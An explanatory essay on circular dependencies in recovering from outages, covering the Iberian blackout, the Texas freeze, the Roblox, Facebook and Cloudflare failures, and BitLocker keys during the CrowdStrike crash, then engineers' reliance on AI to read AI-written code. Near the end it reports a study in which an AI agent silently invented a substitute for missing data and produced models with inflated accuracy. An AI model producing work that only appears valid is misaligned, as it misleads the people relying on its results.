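Operators could restart the grid without knowing why it had collapsed, because the steps of a black start are much the same whatever caused the blackout. But they were then running a grid that might fail the same way again, for reasons they hadn't established. Red Eléctrica responded by applying stricter safety standards from April 30.

The main explanation came on June 16, seven weeks after the blackout, when the Spanish government's committee adopted a report that blamed a chain reaction of rising voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025) submitted its own analysis the same week. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the European panel published the facts on October 3 and its full analysis of the causes on March 20, 2026. This final explanation took almost 11 months, about 500 times as long as restoring Spain's transmission grid.

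The explanation involves reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce it, and power stations can absorb it. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When those plants reduced output shortly after 12:32, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Other plants then disconnected to protect themselves from the high voltage, which reduced absorption further and raised the voltage more. Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in roughly 78 seconds.

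The grid's automatic defenses worked as designed. These defenses cut off customers when the frequency falls, because a falling frequency normally means too little generation. This time the underlying problem was high voltage. The Spanish government's report suggests that cutting off customers may have made things worse by leaving the lines more lightly loaded. Engineers had built the defenses for a kind of failure they understood well, but this was the first European blackout caused by high voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

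The panel also simulated what might have prevented the cascade. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped it. More inertia, meaning more heavy spinning machinery to slow changes in frequency, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe. The simulations were an independent check on the explanation, since they could have shown that extra absorption made no difference.

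The experts could not determine what caused most of the wind and solar disconnections in several regions, although they linked them to overvoltage protection, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout*. The grid also had too few high-speed sensors for the experts to fully reconstruct the earlier oscillations, Digital Substation reports.

Much of the delay came from difficulty obtaining and publishing information. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation on the panel's factual report, describes "significant difficulties" in getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies. The Spanish committee asked 67 organizations for permission to publish what they had told it, and only one simply agreed. Some presumably worried about who would get the blame.

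In this case, people restored the system long before they understood why it had failed, but they hadn't lost their understanding of grids. Engineers already knew how reactive power affects voltage. They had to find out what had happened on one particular day, and experts from grids that had stayed up could lead the investigation.

### Gas that needed electricity in Texas

The Texas grid came close to needing a black start in February 2021. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid, which has only a few small links to its neighbors. Gas-fired power stations made up about half of its generating capacity, according to Argonne National Laboratory (2021). Gas wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors often run on electricity, so part of the power stations' fuel supply depended on the grid.

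In very cold weather in February 2021, 1,045 generating units across Texas and neighboring states had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failed starts, according to *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), slides from an inquiry led by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Of those units, 604 burned gas. Other slides by FERC staff report that by February 17, Texas gas production had fallen 70.1 percent below its January average.

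Most of the failures came directly from ice and cold, which stopped power stations and gas wells. Frozen equipment caused more of the generating outages than fuel shortages did. The dependence of gas and electricity on each other made matters worse once the grid ran short of electricity and ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off customers. Many operators of gas facilities had never told their utility that the facilities were critical, and some had even signed up for payments to switch off in an emergency. Some facilities therefore lost power, which reduced the fuel supply to gas-fired power plants and left the grid with even less electricity.

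A simple calculation shows how much such a circle can matter. Suppose that every 100 megawatts of lost generation leads to power cuts at gas facilities that fuel another 20. Losing those 20 costs a further 4, then 0.8, and so on, until the total reaches 125. In general, if each lost megawatt causes the loss of another g megawatts, an initial loss L grows to

L/(1 − g), as long as g is less than 1.

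With g at 0.5 the loss doubles, and with g at 1 or more it keeps growing until everything is lost. These numbers are invented, and the real effect depended on which circuits utilities cut. But they suggest that utilities have a cheap remedy: keeping the power on at gas facilities and cutting it for other customers instead. Texas has since required gas companies to identify their critical facilities so that utilities can do this.

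The most dangerous moment came early on February 15. Argonne writes that falling temperatures forced another 10 gigawatts of gas capacity offline just after midnight. American grids run at 60 hertz (cycles per second), and the frequency in Texas dropped to about 59.3. It stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, many more generators would have disconnected automatically, and the rest of the grid would probably have followed. Operators prevented this by cutting off power to customers in time.

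A black start might not have gone well. ERCOT had 28 black-start units under contract, 13 primary and 15 backup. More than half had an outage, a reduction in output or a failed start at some point during the storm. These problems didn't necessarily overlap, so they don't show that a restart would have failed. ERCOT officials said afterwards that a total blackout could have lasted weeks or even months, but the grid never went down completely, so that estimate was never tested.

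Spain's experience isn't very reassuring for Texas. Several Spanish regions failed to restart from their own plants in mild spring weather, and recovered because France and Morocco could send power. Texas would have had to restart mostly from its own plants, during a freeze and with little gas.

### Keeping the seed in working order

Multiple black-start units help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a plan includes three units, each with a one in five chance of failing when operators need it. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in 125. If the only cause of failure is a freeze that disables all three, the chance is one in five. A unit that depends on the same pipeline as everything else is a poor choice for restarting the grid, however well its engine works. A later report by federal and Texas regulators examined this risk to restoration plans,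 according to RTO Insider's *FERC Black Start Report Pushes Gas-electric Coordination*.

Tests of black-start units need to account for cold weather. ERCOT's units had contracts and had to pass tests, but a successful start on a mild day is little evidence that a turbine will start in a blizzard. Mondaq's *FERC and NERC Issue Critical Report on February 2021 Freeze* notes that the 2021 inquiry recommended further study of how many black-start units would be available in cold weather.

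Spain had a different weakness. The law required certain plants to provide the service, but the government's report proposed adding penalties for those that failed to, which suggests that the existing rules gave owners little reason to keep the equipment ready. The European panel wants realistic tests at least every three years, including tests of whether a plant that has started can then supply an isolated part of the grid. Testing this matters because several Spanish plants apparently couldn't maintain a stable supply.

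Portugal's regulator told the grid operator to contract two more hydroelectric plants, Baixo Sabor and Alqueva, for black start, the ability to restart without power from the grid. Both have provided this service since the start of 2026, according to Lusa (2026). An official quoted in the same article doubted that more such plants would necessarily help, since a badly coordinated recovery can itself bring the system down.

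An operator can spend a whole career without restarting a national grid, so drills are the only way to learn the coordination it requires. A country that skips them could end up with working plants and nobody who knows how to use them together. The panel recommends joint exercises for grid operators, distributors and major power plants at least every three years.

Grid operators and key power plants also have to talk to each other. The panel wants them to have at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public telephone networks. The Spanish committee suggested satellite phones.

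## Online services whose repair tools ran on the failed service

The engineers who run a large online service usually watch its machines through monitoring software and repair them by sending commands over a network. If the monitoring or the network depends on the service that fails, the engineers are in an availability loop and may not be able to see what went wrong. Spanish operators could restart their grid without knowing why it had collapsed, but an online service restarted that way often soon fails again because the fault is still there.

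### Three days without Roblox

Roblox, a games platform with about 50 million daily players, had this problem twice during a 73-hour outage in October 2021. It published a detailed account about two and a half months later.

The platform ran on more than 18,000 servers. Its software consisted of hundreds of separate services, which looked up each other's locations in Consul before exchanging data. Consul, a HashiCorp program, also tracked which services were healthy and stored various settings. Five machines held Consul's records and elected a leader, which copied each change to the rest. Five more machines only answered queries. Two other essential programs also needed Consul. Nomad decides which server runs what, and Vault hands out the passwords that services use with each other.

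At 1:37 p.m. on Thursday, October 28, engineers noticed that Vault had slowed down and that one Consul machine was unusually busy. Consul typically took about 2 seconds to store a record, up from less than 0.3. By 4:35 p.m. the number of players had fallen to half its usual level, and the whole platform then went down. Staff from HashiCorp joined the engineers, and over the next two days they worked through five explanations.

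| When | Suspected cause | What the engineers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday afternoon | A slow machine | Began replacing it | Consul stayed slow |
| Thursday evening | Too much traffic for the machines | Moved Consul to machines with twice as many processor cores | Consul stayed slow |
| Friday | Thousands of services reconnecting at once | Turned off all nonessential use of Consul, then let it back gradually | Healthy at first, failing again by 2 a.m. on Saturday |
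| Saturday morning | The extra cores in the new machines | Went back to smaller machines | No improvement |
| Saturday afternoon | A new Consul feature called streaming | Turned it off | Back to 0.3 seconds at 3:51 p.m. |

Early on Friday they had also shut Consul down and reset it to a copy of its records from the start of the outage. It looked healthy until they let Roblox's services reconnect, and by 4 a.m. it was as slow as before.

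The engineers could at least tell when an explanation was wrong, because each repair was an independent check. If the explanation behind it had been right, Consul should have recovered. But turning off the nonessential uses took several hours, and moving to bigger machines may have made things worse.

Roblox's engineers were guessing partly because they couldn't see much of what Consul was doing. The monitoring systems that would have shown them relied on Consul. Roblox doesn't say exactly how, but these systems presumably used Consul to find other services, as everything else did. On Saturday the engineers examined the Consul machines directly, with debugging logs and tools that measure what a server's processor is doing. They could start from these because they worked however slow Consul was. The logs and tools showed that records were waiting a long time to be stored, and that the processors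 were spending most of their time stuck in the code for streaming.

Streaming was a way of sending out updates that was meant to save processor time and network capacity. Roblox had turned it on for one service after another over several months. The day before the outage, Roblox turned it on for the service that routes traffic and gave that service 50 percent more machines. Everything worked for a day, so streaming was not an obvious cause. HashiCorp explained that streaming sent updates through fewer internal channels than the old method, so when Consul had to handle very many reads and writes at once, they queued for the same channel. The design of the bigger machines made the queue worse, so the fourth explanation had been partly right.

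Some machines were still slow whenever they became leader. Nobody knew why, so the engineers kept those machines from staying leader and continued restarting the platform. A few days after the outage, HashiCorp traced the slowness to BoltDB, the software Consul used to store its log of changes. BoltDB never shrinks its file when entries are deleted. Instead, it keeps a list of the free pages, which are 4 kilobytes each. Roblox's log file took up 4.2 gigabytes but held only 489 megabytes of data. The other 3.8 gigabytes consisted of nearly a million free pages, and the list of them took up 7.8 megabytes. BoltDB rewrote that list with every new entry, so each time it saved 16 kilobytes or less, it also wrote 7.8 megabytes.

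Roblox was therefore running again before anyone understood the second cause. People later understood it and fixed it by compacting the file.

The loop's share of the 73 hours is hard to estimate. Roblox says that the loop "severely hampered" the early diagnosis, but attributes most of the delay to the difficulty of finding two largely unrelated faults deep inside Consul. HashiCorp had tested streaming at a similar scale without seeing the problem, so better monitoring might not have made the cause obvious. After the engineers turned streaming off, Roblox needed another 25 hours to restore service to everyone.

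Roblox spent part of that time on the caches, which hold temporary copies of data and normally answer a billion requests a second. Its tool for installing them could adjust a large system that was already running, but engineers had not built it to start one from nothing. The tool also had wrong information, probably because of Friday's reset.

Roblox lost no player data in the outage. It has since separated its monitoring from the systems being monitored, moved some critical services to their own Consul clusters, redesigned how it starts its caches, and built the servers and network for a second data center.

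### Facebook's engineers could not log in

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet together on October 4, 2021, three and a half weeks before the Roblox outage. Unlike Roblox's engineers, Facebook's could not reach their servers. The company, which runs all three services, renamed itself Meta later that month.

Facebook (2021) described the sequence the next day:

1. During routine maintenance, somebody issued a command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centers. The command disconnected the whole backbone. A checking tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.
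2. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, lost contact with the data centers. Facebook had set them up to treat this as a sign of a bad connection and to stop advertising the routes to themselves.
3. The DNS servers were still working, but nobody could reach them. That included Facebook's staff, because many of the tools they used to investigate outages depended on DNS.

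The engineers normally reached the data centers over the network that had just failed. Facebook's separate emergency network, known as out-of-band access, was also down, though the company doesn't say why.

So the company sent people to the data centers. This took time because Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment inside hard to modify, even for someone with physical access. ZDNet's *Facebook's giant outage* repeated a New York Times report that engineers couldn't get into the buildings because the outage had disabled their access cards. Facebook's account mentions only the time it took to activate secure access. Once inside, engineers confirmed what had happened and reconnected the backbone.

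Engineers at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, could see some of this from outside. Martinho and Strickx report in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that Facebook sent a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC. The name facebook.com stopped working about ten minutes later and worked again at 21:20, an outage of about five and a half hours. Telecompaper's *Facebook blames 6-hour outage on configuration changes to backbone routers* (2021) gives nearly six hours, and ThousandEyes, which monitors networks, gives more than seven. The longest figure may include the time some apps took to recover fully.

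At Facebook, the circular dependency affected only remote access, not people with permission to enter a building. They seem to have understood the failure soon after they got in. Outsiders know less because Facebook's spokesman had nothing to add to the company's post when Communications of the ACM asked about the faulty checking tool.

### Cloudflare's customers could not log in either

Cloudflare had a similar problem four years later. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, its chief executive, Prince (2025), explains that a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the size of the file it produced. The file lists the characteristics that a machine-learning model uses to tell people from bots. Cloudflare's software had room for 200 characteristics, about three times as many as it normally used, and it crashed when it received a longer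 list.

Cloudflare produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some parts of the database had the new permissions. The file was therefore sometimes good and sometimes bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This confused the staff, who suspected an attack.

Then the page that tells customers about outages went down as well. Cloudflare hosts this page entirely outside its own network so that it will survive a failure like this one. Some of the staff concluded that somebody was attacking both systems, since two unconnected systems were unlikely to fail together by accident. Their reasoning was sensible, but the page had failed by coincidence. A monitoring tool outside the system it reports on is usually more trustworthy than one inside it, but it can still fail during an outage.

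The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC. At 13:05 engineers bypassed the failed software for two important services. By 14:30 they had replaced the bad file with an old one, and most traffic was flowing again. They finished restarting the remaining services at 17:06.

In the meantime, many customers couldn't change their own settings, for example to send visitors around Cloudflare. The control panel for these settings was mostly working, but its login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile had failed with the rest of the network. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) confirms that customers could not log in unless they already had an open session or a token for giving commands automatically. Security systems also kept some Cloudflare staff from the tools they needed, and some internal systems were down because they depended on others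 that were down.

### Servers that failed as soon as they restarted

Cloudflare's customers had trouble logging in again between 14:40 and 15:30, after engineers had restored the good file. So many people were trying to log in that they overloaded the control panel.

Traffic from returning users can be enough to keep a service down. Suppose a service needs 80 servers for its normal traffic and all of them have crashed. If an engineer restarts one and all the traffic goes to it, that server gets 80 times its share and crashes again, and so does the next one. No server can stay up until most of the others are up. The engineer has to turn most users away at first and let them back as capacity returns, much as grid operators reconnect customers in small blocks during a black start.

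Roblox let players back in gradually. It sent most of them to a maintenance page and admitted a randomly chosen share, which it raised by about 10 percentage points at a time. Some players worked out how the scheme worked and exchanged tips on Twitter for getting in early. At Facebook, power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged equipment or caused more crashes.

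Microsoft had the same problem on a larger scale in November 2026, when many customers lost access to their email and other Microsoft 365 services. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's preliminary report. In July, Microsoft had installed a Windows update on its gateway servers, which pass users' connections on to the email service. The update contained a bug that could freeze a server under heavy load, and the bug was worse on machines with more cores. Microsoft had tested the update on machines with fewer cores, so the bug went unnoticed for more than three months.

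On November 12 the gateways were also carrying traffic from Microsoft Teams, and nearly 14 percent of their capacity was out of service. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version, attributes it to planned maintenance. When one server froze, its traffic moved to the next, which then froze too. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding.

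Microsoft's engineers had tools for undoing recent changes, but this change was four months old and the tools could not reverse it quickly, so they had to write an update that restored the old code. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes how waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, so the engineers brought them back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. Microsoft's outage lasted about four times as long as Facebook's, even though Microsoft's engineers could reach their machines. The length of an outage is therefore weak evidence of whether a loop was involved.

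### A separate way in for emergencies

The obvious remedy for most of these loops is to give engineers a second way to see and control their systems that doesn't depend on the first. Engineers call this "break glass" access, after the glass cover on a fire alarm. An AI agent that handles incidents would need it as much as a person does.

Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own security products, so an outage of those products could lock out the people trying to repair them. In November 2025, the company already had backup ways to log in, but only a handful of people could use them, and only for some tools. In a report on its repairs, Cloudflare says it reviewed the tools its engineers need in an emergency and added backup logins for 18 key services. On April 7, 2026, more than 200 employees practiced using them.

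Anyone building a backup way into a system has to make sure it doesn't fail along with the main one. Facebook had two ways in and lost both. A backup also gives attackers another target, which they may prefer if it is less secure. Facebook chose strong everyday security and accepted a slower recovery from a rare accident. This seems defensible for a company that holds billions of people's messages, though a hospital might choose differently.

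The loops are harder to find beforehand than to remove. Cloudflare created one unintentionally by adding a bot check, reasonable in itself, to a login page, so customers had to pass through a failed product to deal with its failure. *Worth Reading* (2023), a networking blog's comment on an earlier Cloudflare outage, argues that growing systems collect hidden circular dependencies, some of which Cloudflare still had two years later, and that only a full disaster-recovery test will uncover them.

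Even companies that test for failures can miss such a dependency. Facebook regularly held "storm" drills, in which it deliberately took a service, a data center or a whole region offline. The drills helped its engineers restart everything safely in October 2021. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of its entire backbone, so it had not discovered that its repair tools would fail too.

### Keys locked inside the system they open

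Passwords and encryption keys can create a tighter circular dependency. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike left about 8.5 million Windows computers unable to start, according to *BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage* (Miller, 2024). The repair was simple. Someone had to start each computer in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. But many organizations encrypt their drives with BitLocker, a Windows feature, and repairing an encrypted computer may require a recovery key.

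Organizations often keep BitLocker recovery keys in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers. The first step in CrowdStrike's *CS BitLocker recovery in Active Directory* (2024) is to look up the key there, which works only if Active Directory is running. It runs on Windows servers, and some of those had crashed too. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that the outage itself kept some organizations from readily getting their keys. Some administrators wrote online that the keys were in a system they could no longer log in to.

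An organization in this position could repair one directory server first and then look up the keys for all its other computers. This failed only if the directory server was also encrypted and its key was stored nowhere else. Even then, a backup or a second directory server in another building would be enough. CrowdStrike's *BitLocker recovery in Microsoft Azure* (2024) warns that the options are "limited" for anyone who has lost a key, and suggests checking whether Microsoft's cloud directory has a copy.

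A workaround that didn't need the key also circulated on social media on the day of the failure, and CrowdStrike published a similar one the next day, calling it experimental. Microsoft released a repair tool that runs from a USB stick, and Windows Central's *Updated CrowdStrike recovery tool can save you from Blue Screen of Death* reported that one of the tool's options might work without a recovery key. On many computers, a security chip unlocks the drive automatically during a normal start. If someone can set the computer to start in safe mode without changing anything the chip checks, the chip still unlocks the drive without anyone typing in a key.

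According to Miller, organizations that hadn't planned for BitLocker recovery had to repair many computers by hand, at considerable expense. However, this was not a permanent loss.

The data can be lost permanently, though, if the chip won't unlock the drive and no copy of the key survives. The only method left is then to guess the key. BitLocker's encryption keys are at least 128 bits long, which allows at least 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possibilities. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years on average to find a 128-bit key. Restoring a yard from old copies or tracing a compiler's history is slow, but people can finish it. Cryptographers design encryption so that even slow methods fail, and the data can't be recovered unless somebody finds a flaw in the design.

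AskWoody's *Lessons learned from CrowdStrike* includes a reader discussion about a computer consultant whose new client didn't know that BitLocker was on until an update locked his drive. It is unclear from the discussion whether this was CrowdStrike's update. The recovery key was not in the client's Microsoft account, where Windows often saves it, and the consultant eventually erased the drive and reinstalled Windows. Most of the client's files were also stored online, but the rest were lost.

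This is only an anecdote, and it is unclear how many people lost data this way in July 2024. The client got a working computer back, but nobody could reconstruct his lost data from what was left. An engineer who has lost an explanation of how a system works is usually better off, because the system is still there to examine, as Roblox's Consul machines were. But if the only copy of the system's code or records were on a drive like this client's, the engineer would have nothing to examine.

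The consultant keeps a copy of every recovery key for business clients who have to encrypt their drives. The copies are in an encrypted file, so the consultant needs to keep that file's key somewhere else.

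## Engineers who need AI to read and repair AI-written software

When Roblox went down in 2021, its engineers had to find faults in software that people had written. At the leading AI companies, AI now writes most new code, and engineers depend on AI to find out what that code does and why it has failed.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects companies' own figures for how much of their code AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave a figure of 80 percent. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into its shared code base. By September the share was over 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90%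 of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

These percentages don't measure dependence by themselves. If engineers read everything the models wrote, they might understand it about as well as they understand a colleague's work. But according to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. If an engineer once needed half a day to carefully read what a colleague wrote in a week, reading a week's work would now take four days.

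Some staff at AI companies have largely stopped reading AI-written code. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote in a *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues quote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He added that researchers and engineers were rapidly becoming more dependent on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, known on X as roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, an OpenAI model, to read what the first had produced. By roon's account, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's report *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

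Bodkin and colleagues chose these quotations to support a proposal, and three people are too few to represent thousands. Anthropic also requires a named human owner and an approval for every change to its code, but people can approve changes they don't understand. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026. This means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person doesn't have to understand the result to do this.

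People can still understand the code, because models write in the same programming languages as people and a competent programmer can read it line by line. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. If they are right, understanding AI-written software again would mostly take time, as long as the company still had people who could read code.

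### Using Claude to repair Claude

Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude running, spoke about using Claude for this work at QCon London, a software conference, on March 17, 2026. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he said that since January he had been asking Claude about faults before opening his monitoring dashboards. But Claude can't do the whole job. He pointed out that his team was hiring, which it might not need to do if a model could answer the emergency calls.

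Palcuie divides incident response into four stages, taken from a US Air Force colonel: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. He considers Claude superhuman at observing, because it can search many logs at once and doesn't get bored, but he doesn't trust it to orient.

Palcuie's best example of observing comes from New Year's Eve, when one of Anthropic's models began returning errors. Claude searched the server records and traced the errors to image-processing code that had run for weeks without this problem. It found that the failing requests contained exactly 22 images each and came from about 200 accounts. These were part of a batch of about 4,000 accounts with the same email pattern, and the other 3,800 had not sent anything yet. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have reported a bug in the image code and wouldn't have alerted the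 team that handles account abuse.

In another incident, a teammate who had joined two or three months earlier and had no on-call training gave Claude the logs from some crashing servers. Claude found the line of code where the servers were crashing before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of the logs.

The failure he described involves a cache. A model produces its answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The servers save intermediate results in the cache so they don't have to process the whole conversation again for every token. If they lose those results, they have to process many conversations from the beginning, which takes computing power that nobody has set aside.

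On Palcuie's graphs of these incidents, requests roughly double just as errors appear, and later both fall together. Every time he shows Claude such a graph, it concludes that demand has risen and that Anthropic needs more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. Adding a note to Claude's instructions fixes this case, but he says it still confuses correlation with causation in the other 99 cases.

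The graph looks much the same under either explanation, so anyone looking at it has to rely on how often each has happened before, or run another test, such as checking the cache. Palcuie knows to suspect the cache because he has seen this outage many times. He worries that Claude's answer would immediately persuade a new colleague.

Claude has the same weakness when it writes reports on past incidents. Palcuie says its reports are readable and about 80 percent right, but it jumps to a single cause and lacks the history of the system, such as why nobody tested a backup database. His team tells Claude to mark uncertain claims, and doesn't treat a report as official until people have resolved every mark. He has seen unreviewed reports spread through a company and cause what he calls "a loss of truth". If engineers then give those reports to Claude as background for the next incident, they create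 a trust loop, in which Claude relies on reports that nobody checked.

Palcuie's biography for the talk mentions the "unenviable task" of fixing Claude without Claude when it goes down. He doesn't describe a separate procedure for this, but he mentions dashboards, logs that he still reads by hand, and a company-wide record of recent changes, all of which would still work. He also spent his first three months on call for the software that serves Claude to users, which he found a stressful but effective way to learn it.

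Another team at Anthropic runs the system that tests new code before release, and for several months Claude has been the first to respond when that system fails. According to Anthropic, Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident begins, and in the fastest cases it names the cause within 4 minutes. It sometimes gets the cause wrong at first, and people can join the investigation at any point. Anthropic published these figures to promote a product and doesn't report how often the first analysis was right.

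This setup could easily create an availability loop, since a failure of Claude would also disable the first responder. But the team keeps Claude's instructions in ordinary text files. One 617-line file records every step an engineer takes when investigating one kind of bug. Engineers can follow it themselves if Claude is down, which makes it a useful seed. Another file is riskier because Claude adds a lesson to it after each incident and reads it before the next investigation. A wrong lesson could mislead Claude repeatedly unless somebody notices.

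### When several models failed at once

On September 3, 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) called it unusual for all three to go down together. The times and causes below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), except the start time of Anthropic's investigation, which comes from Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026).

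| Service | Cause the company gave | Duration (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | An infrastructure problem | Investigation began at 13:26, disruption ended at 16:16 |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | A routing error | About 14:43 to 15:17, with more errors later |
| Grok | An outage at a computing center in Memphis | About three and a half hours for some services |

The three outages may or may not have had a common cause. SpaceXAI apologized to "impacted compute partners", but Xinhua found no public confirmation of a connection. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* also leaves open whether they were a coincidence or came from something the companies unknowingly shared. This matters to anyone who keeps a second model as a backup, because two models that run in the same data center can fail together, just as black-start plants can when they depend on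 the same gas pipeline.

Cornelißen writes that people using coding agents couldn't switch that morning because all three obvious alternatives were down. An older Claude model wouldn't have helped either, since the outage affected seven models, old and new. But OpenAI's first outage lasted about 34 minutes, so all three services were probably down together for much less than three hours. Some Codex users also had to reconnect their phones afterwards.

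Google's Gemini seems to have been a partial substitute. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) quotes a user who said Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only coding model still available. Google's status page showed no problems, but hundreds of people reported problems to an outage-tracking site.

Apart from such posts, there is little evidence of what users did. Nobody seems to have counted how many switched to another model, worked by hand or simply waited, and none of these reports mentions a system that people couldn't repair. Three hours is also too short to test for a skill loop, because programmers who can't work without AI and those who prefer not to would probably both wait for the service to return.

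Anthropic's own repair is more informative because the failure of its public service didn't stop its engineers from fixing it. They identified the cause 15 minutes after they began investigating and deployed a fix almost two and a half hours later. It is unclear whether they had a working copy of Claude to help them. If they did, it was a kind of out-of-band access, like the emergency network that failed at Facebook.

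A much longer interruption began on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later, on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic's less advanced models and those of other companies remained available, so a program could have become unrepairable only if neither those models nor any available engineer could repair it. Engineers had also managed without the two withdrawn models until Anthropic released them, so the interruption mainly tested whether people could go back to slightly weaker tools.

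A company running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept using it through both interruptions, though the model might be weaker than the best ones.

### Whether engineers still learn the work

Palcuie is more worried about what happens when Claude works. If it finds the fault and suggests undoing a recent change, an engineer who simply approves may learn nothing. Palcuie says that experienced people are good at handling incidents because they have suffered through earlier ones. Beginners used to learn on easy incidents, and if Claude handles those, they may be unprepared for a hard one that Claude can't solve. Senior engineers may also lose a strong incentive to fix a recurring fault properly if it no longer wakes them at 3 a.m.

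*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized experiment that tested part of this worry. Fifty-two programmers, most of them early in their careers, worked on two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50 percent and the other group averaged 67 percent, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill that people need most when the AI is wrong. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily have been due to chance. Shen and Tamkin concluded that AI use "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities", a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote.

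Results varied widely around the averages. People who let the assistant write everything generally did badly, while those who asked it to explain its code, or asked about concepts and wrote the code themselves, did much better. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these habits, so the better learners may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after a short task, so it can't show what happens over years. The experiment is good evidence that AI can prevent learning, but a skill loop also requires that people can't learn without AI, and the experiment isn't good evidence of that.

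Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (October 2026) studied people who already had some expertise. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, they gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists a task that a large software company had used in hiring. The participants had 30 minutes to work with an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave.

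The data didn't record who had left, which the instructions mentioned. When the researchers gave the agent the task in a single request, it made up a substitute for the missing record and then predicted that substitute from the same data. For example, a program might mark everyone who sends few emails as having left, then find that sending few emails predicts leaving. A model built this way had a reported accuracy of 90 percent or more but had learned nothing about who leaves. Like Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge, its test would have succeeded whatever the truth was.

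Of the 20 participants, 15 produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to produce something invalid. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, so they understood more but completed less of the task. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and engaged, but their work was no better.

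Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses, which is appropriate for a study of 20 people doing one task that the researchers chose because the agent fails at it. The 30-minute limit also forced participants to choose between understanding the work and finishing it, whereas the original applicants had several days and no AI. Still, the study suggests how a team could lose its understanding without noticing, since the work that people understood least was often the work that looked most complete.

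### Learning from old code

AI can also help people understand programs that nobody around them understands anymore. Many large companies rely on software whose authors retired long ago and left few notes. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the bank Morgan Stanley had built a tool on OpenAI's models that turns old code into plain-English descriptions, which programmers can use to rewrite the code in a modern language. The bank said the tool had processed nine million lines that year and saved 280,000 hours of work. That is about one hour for every 32 lines, so the bank evidently expected the job to be very slow without AI.

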